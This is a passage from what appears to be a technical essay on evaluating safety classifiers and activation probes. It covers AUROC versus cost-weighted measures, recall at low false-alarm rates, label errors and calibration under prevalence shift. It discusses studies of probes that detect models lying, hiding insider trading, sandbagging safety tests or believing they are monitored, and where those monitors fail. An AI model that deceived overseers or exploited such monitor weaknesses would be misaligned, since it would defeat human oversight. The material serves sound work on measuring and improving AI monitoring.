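where L is the classifier's average minimum loss and L_max is the loss of a classifier that cannot separate the classes at all. H is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, interpret it as the fraction of the expected minimum loss that the classifier removes.

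Hand tested whether the choice between AUROC and H matters on a small set of bank customers. A logistic model that used age, children, other dependants and phone ownership had an AUROC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. A second model, based on housing and loan payments, had a higher AUROC, 0.591, but a lower H, 0.035. The two measures can therefore rank models differently on real data. But both models were barely better than chance, and Hand gives no margin of error for the 0.003 difference in H, so the example provides little evidence about how often the choice of measure matters when comparing good classifiers.

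An evaluator still has to choose the weights, ideally based on what she knows about the costs. Hand also proposed a default, the Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. This is a poor default for rare labels because it puts only 0.03% of the weight on cases where a miss is worse than 100 false alarms.

Researchers working with very rare positives, in one case with a prevalence of 0.032%, raised this problem. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) responded in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* with a new default, Beta(1 + π, 2 − π), which peaks at c = π. They support it with the example of card fraud, where checking a legitimate payment may cost little more than a phone call, while missing a fraudulent one may cost thousands of dollars.

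The new default helps less than its peak suggests, because the distribution is so wide. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about 2% of the weight falls on ratios above 100, and half falls on ratios below about 2.4. An evaluator with a rough idea of the costs can do better by using their formula for a narrower distribution around her own estimate:

Beta((k − 2) × c + 1, (k − 2) × (1 − c) + 1)

Here c is her estimate, and a larger k means she is more confident in it. With c = 1/101 and k = 1,000, nearly all of the weight lies between 50 and 200 false alarms per miss.

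### Which thresholds will operators choose?

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) accept Hand's algebra but reject the assumption that operators always find the best threshold. An operator may know nothing about ROC curves, and the threshold that is best on validation data may not be best later.

They instead imagine someone who picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. If every value of c is equally likely, the expected loss (on a scale where equal costs give the error rate) is

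2π(1 − π) × (1 − AUROC) + [π² + (1 − π)²] / 2

The distribution of costs is now the same for every classifier, and a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. They also point out that Hand's objection never applied to AUROC interpreted as the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative. They recommend the area under the cost curve to evaluators who want to assume the best thresholds. The cost curve plots minimum loss against a combination of costs and prevalence, and H is a variant of the area under it with different weights.

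Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, extend the argument to other ways of choosing a threshold. They compare model A, which has an AUROC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33, with model B, which ranks worse (0.67) but has a better Brier score (0.24). The expected losses, with all values of c equally likely, are:

| How the operator sets the threshold | Model A | Model B |
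|---|---|---|
| Always at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the cost-based cut-off, taking the scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share flagged rises in step with the relative cost of a miss | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The expected loss depends on accuracy in the first row, on the Brier score in the second and on AUROC in the third. Model A is better only if the operator uses its scores for ranking.

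If operators choose thresholds that minimise their losses, Hand is right that AUROC compares classifiers under different cost assumptions. If they instead choose thresholds in one of the ways that these replies describe, AUROC is a coherent measure of expected loss.

Neither of those ways of choosing a threshold makes much sense for a rare label. Using the score of a random case as the threshold means flagging half the traffic on average. At a prevalence of 0.1%, improving the AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the expected loss only from 0.500 to 0.499, because false alarms make up almost all of it. Under the rule in the third row of the table, an operator who considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms would flag 99% of requests. Flach and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that real thresholds are rarely optimal. That is a reason to measure the loss at the threshold the operator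 will use, instead of averaging over thresholds she would never choose.

### A false-alarm budget

Some operators can't say how many wasted reviews are as bad as one successful cyberattack, but they know how many false alarms their reviewers can handle. They can use the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which sets a limit on the FPR and selects the classifier and threshold with the highest TPR within it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule under such a limit flags the cases whose data are most probable under the positive class relative to the negative class. The example probe's scores already rank requests this way, so the operator needs only a threshold, which is 2.33 for an FPR limit of 1%.

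Tyagi and Heimersheim follow this criterion when they report recall at a 1% FPR. AUROC is related to it as well. Hand notes that if every share of the population is equally likely to be the share selected for follow-up, the average TPR is

π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

For a rare label, the AUROC almost exactly equals recall averaged over all review capacities, from none of the traffic to all of it. The example probe's AUROC of 0.961 is therefore roughly its average recall over that range, but an operator has only one capacity, usually near the bottom of it.

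A budget still implies a cost ratio. With the example probe in the example traffic, a 1% FPR limit is the best choice if a miss costs as much as about 68 false alarms, and a 0.1% limit is best if a miss costs as much as about 10. Raising the FPR from 1% to 1.5% would catch 60 more harmful requests per million and add about 83 false alarms for each one caught. An operator who considers a miss as costly as 100 false alarms should therefore ask for more reviewers.

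The implied ratio also depends on the classifier, much as in Hand's objection to AUROC. For a better probe, with a mean of 3.5 for harmful requests, the same 1% limit implies a ratio of about 133. This dependence is reasonable if the limit reflects a fixed number of reviewers, because their time is worth more when the probe helps them find more harm. It is harder to defend if the operator could hire more people and picked 1% only because it is a round number.

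Operators should also decide whether to limit the FPR or the total number of flags. The two limits have almost the same effect while harmful requests are rare, but their effects differ during an attack. Suppose harmful requests increase from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. With a fixed FPR of 1%, the example probe still catches 57% of them, but the number of flags per million requests rises from about 10,600 to 15,600. If the system instead always flags the 10,000 highest-scoring requests per million, the workload stays the same, but recall falls from 56% to 48%.

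An operator has to estimate the threshold from a sample of benign requests, and guaranteeing that false positives stay within the limit takes a larger sample than meeting the limit on average. An operator can also combine a limit with error costs. Google DeepMind, for example, weights the different errors of its Gemini probes.

### F1, Matthews correlation and Youden's index

Many papers reduce the confusion matrix at one threshold to a single number. Each such number implies a trade-off between misses and false alarms, which we can find by choosing the threshold that maximises that number.

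**Youden's index** is Peirce's measure, TPR − FPR. It gives the two rates equal weight, so it treats a miss as (1 − π)/π times as costly as a false alarm. Its maximum is proportional to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic used in credit scoring. Hand argues that people choose these weights for convenience and that the weights are almost certainly wrong for their problem.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of actual positives. Flagging one more case that has probability p of being positive adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half of the current F1. The best cut-off is therefore half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach, so the implied cost ratio depends on both the classifier and the prevalence.

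The **Matthews correlation coefficient** is the correlation between the flags and the true labels:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the example probe, the best thresholds are:

| Measure | Balanced test | Example traffic | Cost of a miss implied in traffic, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.25 | 4.01 | 1 |
| Matthews correlation | 1.25 | 3.40 | 4.6 |
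| F1 | 1.17 | 3.24 | 7 |
| Youden's index | 1.25 | 1.25 | 999 |

The four measures give nearly the same result on a balanced test, but in the example traffic their best thresholds catch from 6.5% to 89% of harmful requests. A developer who tunes the threshold on a balanced test and keeps it for live traffic accepts a ratio of at least 999, whichever measure she used.

In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) recommend the MCC for every binary classification study. Their best argument is that the MCC is high only when precision, recall, the true negative rate and the share of unflagged cases that are negative are all high, which a high AUROC does not guarantee. They also object that AUROC includes the quarter of the ROC plot where fewer than half of the positives and fewer than half of the negatives are classified correctly. That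 quarter adds 0.25 to the AUROC of every classifier whose curve passes above it, so it does not affect most comparisons.

Chicco and Jurman calculate the coefficient at a cut-off of 0.5, a convention they admit is arbitrary. There, the coefficient in the example traffic is 0.21 for the calibrated example probe and 0.08 with balanced training. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the 0.5 cut-off is far from the best threshold for both versions of the probe. Even at a threshold of 3.40, where the coefficient reaches its maximum of 0.25, the probe misses 82% of the harmful requests.

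## Does a high AUROC mean good detection at a low false-alarm rate?

An operator who must limit false alarms needs to know what share of harmful requests a probe catches within that limit, and AUROC does not measure this. The example probe, with an AUROC of 0.961, catches 80% of harmful requests at an FPR of 5%, 57% at 1% and 28% at 0.1%. Another probe with the same AUROC could catch far more or far less at these rates.

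### Three probes with an AUROC of 0.961

Suppose the benign scores keep their mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, but the harmful scores have a different spread. If their mean is m and their standard deviation is s, then

AUROC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

so we can choose a mean for each spread that keeps the AUROC at 0.961. The last four columns show the share of harmful requests caught at each FPR:

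| Standard deviation of harmful scores | Mean | 0.1% FPR | 1% FPR | 5% FPR | 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% | 24% | 75% | 99% |
| 1 (example probe) | 2.50 | 28% | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 3.95 | 67% | 79% | 88% | 94% |

At a 1% FPR in the example traffic, all three probes raise the same number of false alarms, but the narrow one finds 242 of the 1,000 harmful requests and the wide one finds 792.

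The threshold for a 1% FPR is 2.33 in all three rows, because it depends only on the benign scores. Most of the narrow probe's harmful scores fall just below it. A harmful request that scores 1.98 outranks 97.6% of benign requests, so it contributes 0.976 to the average that gives the AUROC, although the operator never sees it. If it scored 3.09, it would outrank 99.9% of benign requests and the operator would catch it, but its contribution would rise by only 0.023. The wide probe scores most harmful requests far above the threshold, which adds little to its AUROC, but it scores a few below the average benign request, which lowers its AUROC a lot.

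FPRs below 1% take up a hundredth of the ROC plot's width, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area under the curve. This range contributes 0.007 to the wide probe's AUROC and 0.001 to the narrow probe's. The narrow probe makes up the difference by catching, on average, 0.6 percentage points more of the harmful requests at FPRs above 1%. A partial AUC up to an FPR of 1% would distinguish the two probes.

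If we don't assume that scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.961 is compatible with any recall from 0 to 97% at a 1% FPR. Recall is zero if 1% of benign requests score above every harmful one, and that alone lowers the AUROC by only 0.01.

### Probe studies that report both figures

Many studies of probes still rely mainly on the AUROC. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares ways of detecting lies from a model's internal states, uses it as the primary metric and leaves strict limits on the FPR to future work. That is reasonable for studying how well the internal states separate truthful statements from deceptive ones, but an operator needs to know what fraction of deceptive statements a detector catches at a low FPR, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

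Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give both figures for five probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open-weight model. Some of their probes use logistic regression. Others use the difference of means, which scores a text by how far its activations lie along the line from the average negative to the average positive. These are some of their results for high-stakes situations and for sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false belief:

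| Test | Probe | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, similar to training data | Difference of means, all tokens | 0.962 | 40% |
| | Logistic regression, last token | 0.968 | 68% |
| | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.993 | 86% |
| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic regression, last token | 0.686 | 5.5% |
| | Difference of means, all tokens | 0.737 | 2.3% |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | Attention probe | 0.861 | 5% |
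| | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | 20% |

The first two probes have almost the same AUROC, but one catches 40% of the high-stakes cases and the other 68%. Part of that gap may be chance, because the test has only 500 low-stakes cases and the five that score highest determine the threshold at a 1% FPR. With 500 benign requests, the example probe's recall at a measured 1% FPR could range from about 40% to 70%, even with unlimited harmful requests.

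On the test that resembles the training data, the five probes rank in the same order by AUROC and by recall, so an operator can learn something from a large difference in AUROC. On real conversations, the two rankings differ. The last-token probe has the lowest AUROC of the five, but its recall is more than twice that of the difference-of-means probe with an AUROC of 0.737. Both recalls are too low to be of much use.

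The contrast is sharper in work on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (*AgentDecept*, 2026) recorded agents doing everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox, and looked for reports that misled the user. They replayed the records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. On records from Google's Gemini models, their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 19% of the deceptive records at a 1% FPR. It caught 57% at 2% and 100% at 5%.

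This resembles the narrow probe in the first table, with most positives just below the strictest threshold. However, the test had only 37 deceptive records, so the 19% recall is seven records, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 34%. The FPR is also per turn, while the recall is per record. Records average 16 turns, so more than 1% of honest records would probably trigger an alarm.

In an audit of alarm policies, Gao found an AUROC of 0.957 and a recall of 64% within a 5% false-alarm budget.

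### Apollo Research's deception probes

In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, whose method later researchers often use as a baseline. To train the probe, they paired factual statements with two kinds of system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation), one calling for honesty and one for deception. They cut the last five words from each statement, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations of the last five remaining tokens. To score an answer, they averaged the probe's scores over the answer's tokens.

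The probe was tested on Llama-3.3-70B in settings unlike the training data. In one, the model conceals insider trading. In another, it deliberately does badly on safety tests. In a third, called Roleplaying, it plays a character with a reason to lie. On Roleplaying, the probe's AUROC was 0.964, and its published recall was 96% at a 1% FPR.

That recall depended on an apparent error in setting the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving re-implemented the method at the UK's AI Security Institute (*Did you lie?*, 2026). For a 1% FPR, the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The method's released code instead pooled the token scores from all the ordinary answers and used the score that 1% of *tokens* exceed. With the threshold set on whole answers, recall on Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%.

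Since recall fell, the correct threshold must be higher than the old one. This is surprising, because averages usually vary less than single-token scores. The old threshold may have been too low because long answers supply most of the pooled tokens, so short answers with high averages had little influence on it. An error like this doesn't change the AUROC. Cooney and colleagues add that the Apollo researchers themselves had noted that the threshold was unstable, and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could change recall a great deal.

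Detection at a given FPR also depends on the choice of negatives. The 1% FPR is for answers to Alpaca prompts, a public collection of ordinary instructions unrelated to deception, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest answer from a character who has a reason to lie. Bajwa and Poesio used those harder negatives when they applied much the same method to Llama-3.1-8B. Their best probe on Roleplaying had an AUROC of 0.706 and caught 8% of the deceptive answers at a 1% FPR. They think the smaller model explains the lower AUROC. The gap between 73% and 8% doesn't measure the effect of either the model or the negatives alone, because both differ.

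Cooney and colleagues also tested the method on models that they had trained to lie, and compared it with a probe of their own. Their probe is trained on cases where someone asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and it uses the activations at the yes-or-no answer. Both probes had thresholds set for a 1% FPR on Alpaca. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, so 0.5 is chance:

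| Probe | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo method | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up question | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies. But the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that its TPR minus its FPR is 0.04, so it flags lies only four percentage points more often than honest answers. The follow-up probe flags lies 30 points more often. On prompted lies, the Apollo probe had both the higher AUROC and the higher balanced accuracy.

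### Streaming probes and technical terms

A probe may need a high threshold because a particular kind of benign request gets high scores. For probes that detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, legitimate technical questions are the main problem, because microbiologists use many of the same words as someone planning an attack.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trace these false alarms to how streaming probes combine scores. A streaming probe updates its score as the model writes. The design from *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses sliding windows of 16 tokens, but its training gives most weight to the windows with the highest average scores, so a few alarming words can decide the outcome.

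Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows. For benign training examples, it also adds a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows differ widely, which discourages isolated spikes. The design is meant to raise an alarm only when several parts of a text score highly. However, neighbouring windows overlap, so one extreme token can still raise all eight scores, and the evidence for the design therefore comes from its test results.

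On two sets of biological conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, He et al. report that the AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, while the TPR at a 1% FPR rose by 35.55%. They don't say whether that 35.55% is in percentage points or relative to the old rate. The 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC is in percentage points, so the 35.55% probably is too.

Log-space AUROC is the average TPR over a range of FPRs, here 0.1% to 10%, with FPR on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The three probes with an ordinary AUROC of 0.961 have log-space AUROCs of 0.34, 0.57 and 0.79. Like partial AUC, log-space AUROC depends on the chosen range, but it is steadier than the TPR at a single FPR. In the biological tests, log-space AUROC rose from 65% to 82%. A language model fine-tuned to classify the same texts also reached 82%, with 344 times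 as many trained parameters.

The result depends heavily on which benign texts the evaluator chooses. In the chemical tests, He and colleagues compared the same 895 harmful requests with several sets of benign ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the new probe's log-space AUROC was:

| Benign texts | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|
| School and college science questions (MMLU) | 99.9% |
| Ordinary chats with a language model | 88% |
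| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 81% |
| Harmless chemistry questions from real chats | 68% |

Testing the probe only on the exam questions would make it look nearly perfect. The last row is closest to the traffic that would cause most false alarms in use.

He and colleagues also built a test of 448 harmless prompts containing 64 alarming biological terms. The prompts include crossword clues, corrections of typing errors and questions about word origins. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this test than on the main biological one, and so did the fine-tuned text classifier, so the dependence on keywords isn't unique to probes. In one prompt, a novelist wants a name for a fictional disease and suggests "Neo-Ebola". The older probe flags this prompt, but the new one does not. Most of the probes, including the new one, still flag people asking how to win *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading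 a disease. He and colleagues acknowledge that long professional conversations full of technical terms remain difficult, and that they did not test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

### When a surface cue gives a perfect score

A keyword that appears in both classes causes false alarms. But if a cue appears in every positive and in no negative, the probe gets an excellent test score without detecting the property its developer intended.

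One developer found such a case in 2026 while auditing a probe meant to detect whether a language model believes it is being monitored. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00, which fell to 0.50 when the developer removed a single tag from the prompt. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length made almost no difference. The tag marked the monitored cases, so the probe only had to detect the tag's effect on the activations.

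Recall at a low FPR would not have exposed this fault, because an AUROC of 1.00 means recall is 100% at every FPR. The log-space AUROC and AUPRC are perfect too. Any measure computed on that test set would miss the fault, so the evaluator needs a different test set.

A simple check is to train a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses features such as word counts or length, and test it on the same cases as the probe. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the test provides no evidence that the activations add anything. The same 2026 audit applied this check to a probe for refusals, using harmful and harmless prompts that shared trigger words. The probe's AUROC was 0.97 and the baseline's was 0.59, so the words alone could not account for the probe's result.

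Probes often outperform baselines by only a small margin. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of when language models are sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems, reports an AUROC of 0.766 for a probe on hidden states and 0.705 for a baseline that combines nine other features. Computing those features still requires a forward pass, so the baseline uses more than the text alone. The test covers 135 families of problems, and the 95% interval for another of the study's probes runs from 0.65 to 0.82, so a lead of 0.06 is weak evidence that the probe is better. Despite its AUROC of 0.705, the baseline detects only 14% of positives at a 10% FPR, barely more than the 10% that random flagging would detect.

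How much a strong text baseline matters depends on the claim. An operator who wants to stop requests for weapons can accept a probe that relies on wording if it works on her traffic, though a text classifier might then work as well. A researcher who claims to detect a belief or an intention needs the probe to outperform the text baseline. That baseline also has to include everything the model read. Bajwa and Poesio use only the tokens of the assistant's answer, because their system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive". But a language model computes each token's activations using the text before it, so the answer's activations can still contain traces of the prompt.

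Their deception tests suggest that the logistic regression probe with averaged tokens may partly detect that the prompt calls for deception, rather than detecting a lie. In one test, the honest and deceptive versions have the same question and answer, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes the answer a lie. The probe had an AUROC of 0.974 there, on 54 examples. This test resembles the training data, in which only the prompt differs. In Roleplaying, where the situation is the same and the answers differ, the probe's AUROC was 0.706. They also say that they did not check whether their sycophancy probes can distinguish sycophancy from honest agreement, which also repeats what the user said.

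### Who decides what counts as deception?

All of these figures assume that the labels are right. A reviewer can usually tell from the text whether a request seeks help with a weapon, but it is harder to establish whether a model is lying. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case under this definition. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

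Labels based on behaviour can also be wrong. One public dataset labels a model as lying if it answers a question about dangerous science correctly in harmless contexts and incorrectly when the context suggests harm. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the answers marked as correct, and it disagreed with them in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The second model makes mistakes too, but after checking some of the underlying questions by hand, the researchers suspected that about a third of them had faulty answer keys.

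For their own tests, they trained models to reason openly about a hidden belief and deny it in their answers. One model believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but answers that it has no information about the user's gender when asked. This setup gives better evidence of a belief, but it restricts the test to lies that show up in the model's written reasoning.

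Zhang and colleagues count a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user, judged against the record of what the agent had seen and done. The agent's beliefs and intentions do not affect the label. An honest report of a failed task does not count as deceptive. A language model applies these rules, with three votes per record, so the labels still depend on its judgement.

Label errors especially distort measurements at a low FPR. Suppose that 5% of the test cases labelled benign are really harmful, and that the example probe scores them like any other harmful request. Its measured AUROC falls only from 0.961 to 0.938. But the mislabelled cases have some of the highest scores among those labelled benign, so the threshold for a measured 1% FPR rises from 2.33 to 3.37, and recall drops from 57% to 19%. An evaluator should read the highest-scoring negatives before blaming the probe for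 such a result.

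## Does a probe's probabilities hold when the data change?

The probability that a request is harmful, given its score, depends on how common harmful requests are. A probe's probabilities can therefore be calibrated on one set of requests and badly wrong on another, even if it gives the same kinds of request the same scores. If only the prevalence has changed and the developer knows the new value, she can correct the probabilities without retraining the probe.

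### Correcting for a new prevalence

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request with a given score is harmful are

odds of harm = odds among all requests × (density among harmful / density among benign)

Under label shift, the two densities are the same in the training data and in live traffic. Only the first factor changes, so the developer can replace the training odds with the traffic odds:

log odds in traffic = log odds from the probe + ln(traffic odds) − ln(training odds)

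For the example probe with balanced training, the training odds are 1:1, and their logarithm is 0. In the example traffic the odds are 1:999, with a logarithm of −6.91. A request that scores 2.33 has log odds of 2.70 according to the probe, which is a probability of 94%. Adding −6.91 gives −4.21, or 1.5%. The same calculation for other scores and prevalences gives:

| Score | Balanced data | One in a hundred | One in a thousand |
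|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2.33 | 94% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 4.00 | 99.9% | 91% | 49% |

Every request's log odds move by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula. He pointed out that the developer needs only the ratio of the two densities, which the classifier's output already contains. If the prevalence is unknown at training time, he considered it reasonable to train on equal numbers of positives and negatives and correct the probabilities later. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, had case-control studies in mind, where researchers recruit patients and healthy people separately. Probe developers collect harmful and benign requests in much the same way.

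Elkan's theorem concerns true probabilities, so the correction doesn't remove other errors in the probe's outputs. Suppose overfitting makes the example probe's log odds 25% too large. On balanced data, the probe gives a request that scores 4 a probability of 99.98% instead of 99.90%, which hardly matters. After the correction for the example traffic, the probability is 84% instead of 49%. A developer should therefore check the calibration slope before adding the constant.

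### What resampling and class weights do

Many developers balance their training data because they believe that a rare label harms training. Random undersampling discards negatives until the classes are equal, and random oversampling duplicates positives. SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, creates artificial positives at random points on the lines between real positives and their nearest positive neighbours. Class weights have nearly the same effect as duplication, so a developer who uses them has to put the weighted odds into the correction formula instead of the odds from the raw counts. If 100 harmful and 10,000 benign examples are weighted so that each class has the same total weight, the training odds are 1:1, and using 1:100 would make the corrected odds 100 times too high.

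*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tests these methods most directly. It simulated training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients with 3 to 24 predictors, fitted logistic regressions with and without balancing, and tested each model on 100,000 new cases. Each of the 24 scenarios was run 2,000 times. Balancing never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it.

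The label-shift formula predicts how far balancing should distort the probabilities. The calibration intercept, which is negative when probabilities are too high, should equal the logarithm of the real odds:

| Share of positives | Predicted intercept | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |

When the researchers refitted only the intercept on the original data, the medians returned to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling left about 25 positives and 25 negatives for a model with 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge. Refitting the intercept doesn't change the slope, so it can't fix the overly extreme probabilities that SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, duplication produced.

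Balancing made the models catch more positives at a threshold of 50%, which is probably why it is popular. van den Goorbergh and colleagues show on real data that lowering the threshold does the same. They predicted which ovarian tumours were malignant, in data where 19% were. Without balancing, a logistic model had a TPR of 31% and an FPR of 4% at the 50% threshold. Lowering the threshold to the prevalence or balancing the training data gave a TPR of 69% to 75% and an FPR of 22% to 26%. But the balanced models greatly overstated the risk, and a doctor who used their probabilities to decide whom to treat, with a cut-off of 30% or more, would have done more harm than by treating nobody.

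These results cover logistic regression, the most common kind of probe. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) covers other algorithms. It retrained clinical models on ten datasets with 605,842 patients, and in several cases the models' original developers did the retraining. The AUROC changed by −0.002 with duplication, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE, while the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, always predicting the prevalence gives a Brier score of only 0.038 when 4% of cases are positive, as in one of the datasets.

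*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets and found that SMOTE raised the ECE by only 0.009, which its gains in ranking usually outweighed. Undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 negatives per positive. The paper attributes this mainly to the small training sets that undersampling leaves, but it also reports that the prevalence correction restores calibration, which suggests that the changed prevalence was the main cause. The correction did not work for SMOTE, because artificial positives change the distribution within the positive class.

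Researchers also disagree about whether recalibration is a complete remedy. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that Platt scaling or isotonic regression removed the damage to calibration with almost no loss of AUROC. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, as summarised by Andersen and colleagues, recalibration did not always correct it. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues applied a correction to models trained on artificially balanced data, including data from a large stroke trial. The correction generally improved calibration and left the AUROC unchanged. The problem is easy to overlook in the wider literature because, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), none of the 71 empirical studies it reviewed reports a measure of calibration.

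The clinical researchers recommend leaving the data as they are, and Elkan gave similar advice in 2001. A probe developer can rarely do this, because a natural sample would contain too few harmful requests. She can still keep all her benign examples and correct the probe's probabilities for prevalence afterwards.

### Estimating prevalence from the flags

The correction needs the prevalence in traffic, which the operator usually doesn't know. She does know what share of requests the probe flags. That share consists of true and false positives:

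flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

At a threshold of 2.33, the example probe flags 1.056% of the example traffic. Subtracting the FPR of 1% leaves 0.056%, and dividing by 0.559 gives the true prevalence, 0.1%.

The estimate is fragile because it comes from a small difference between two much larger numbers. Suppose the operator assumes the 1.0% FPR measured in testing, but the FPR in traffic is 1.1%. The flag rate is then 1.156% and the estimated prevalence is 0.28%, nearly three times the true value. If the FPR in traffic is 0.9%, the estimate is negative. An error in the TPR matters much less. If the probe catches 50% of harmful requests instead of 57%, the estimate is only 12% too low.

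To estimate the prevalence to within 20%, an operator would have to know the FPR to within about 0.011 percentage points, which would take about three million requests known to be benign. Even with the exact TPR and FPR, a prevalence estimate based on the flag count from one million requests would vary by chance between about 0.06% and 0.14%.

A higher threshold makes the formula less sensitive to errors in the FPR. If the assumed FPR is 0.1% and the true FPR is a tenth higher, the estimated prevalence rises by 36% instead of almost tripling. But such a low FPR is harder to measure.

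Reading some of the flagged requests works much better. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of the roughly 10,600 flagged requests per million, they will find about 108 harmful ones. Scaling that count up to all the flagged requests and dividing by the TPR gives the prevalence to within about 18%. This method doesn't use the FPR, but it requires an accurate TPR, which the operator can't learn from flagged requests alone.

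Saerens and colleagues instead use the whole distribution of scores. Their procedure starts with the training prevalence and corrects every probability with the formula above. It then takes the average corrected probability as the new prevalence and repeats both steps until the estimate settles. They report that it estimated prevalence better than a standard procedure, and that the corrected outputs always classified more accurately than the original ones when the prevalence had changed. The procedure needs no new labels, but it relies on label shift. If the scores of benign examples rise, it can overestimate how common harm is.

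### When the cases within a class change

Suppose security professionals start using the language model and send 1% of its benign requests. Their requests score 2 on average, with the same spread as other requests. The prevalence of harmful requests is still 0.1%, so the correction formula does not change the probabilities. But the chance that a request scoring 4 is harmful falls from 49% to 16%, because many more benign requests now score that high.

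Correcting the probabilities with a prevalence estimated from the flag rate would move them in the wrong direction. The FPR at a threshold of 2.33 has risen from 1% to 1.36%, so the operator would estimate a prevalence of 0.75% and give the request that scores 4 a probability of 88%. Reviewers who read a sample of flagged requests would avoid this mistake, because they would find as many harmful requests as before among a larger number of flags.

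An attack can change the harmful class in a similar way. If a new method of disguising harmful requests lowers their scores, the TPR falls, and both ways of estimating prevalence from flags will underestimate it.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption of label shift. Its algorithm treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and uses unlabelled data to estimate how their shares have changed. This could help if security professionals were already a small group in the probe's training data. The algorithm assumes that each subclass keeps the same distribution, so it can't account for an entirely new kind of request.

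### The high-stakes probes

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes for high-stakes conversations on data that differed from the training data in much more than prevalence. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model first described pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then wrote messages that people in those situations might send. The researchers varied the language, length, tone and style. They also removed examples containing the most revealing words, such as "minor" or "trivial", because a classifier based on word counts could otherwise predict the label too easily.

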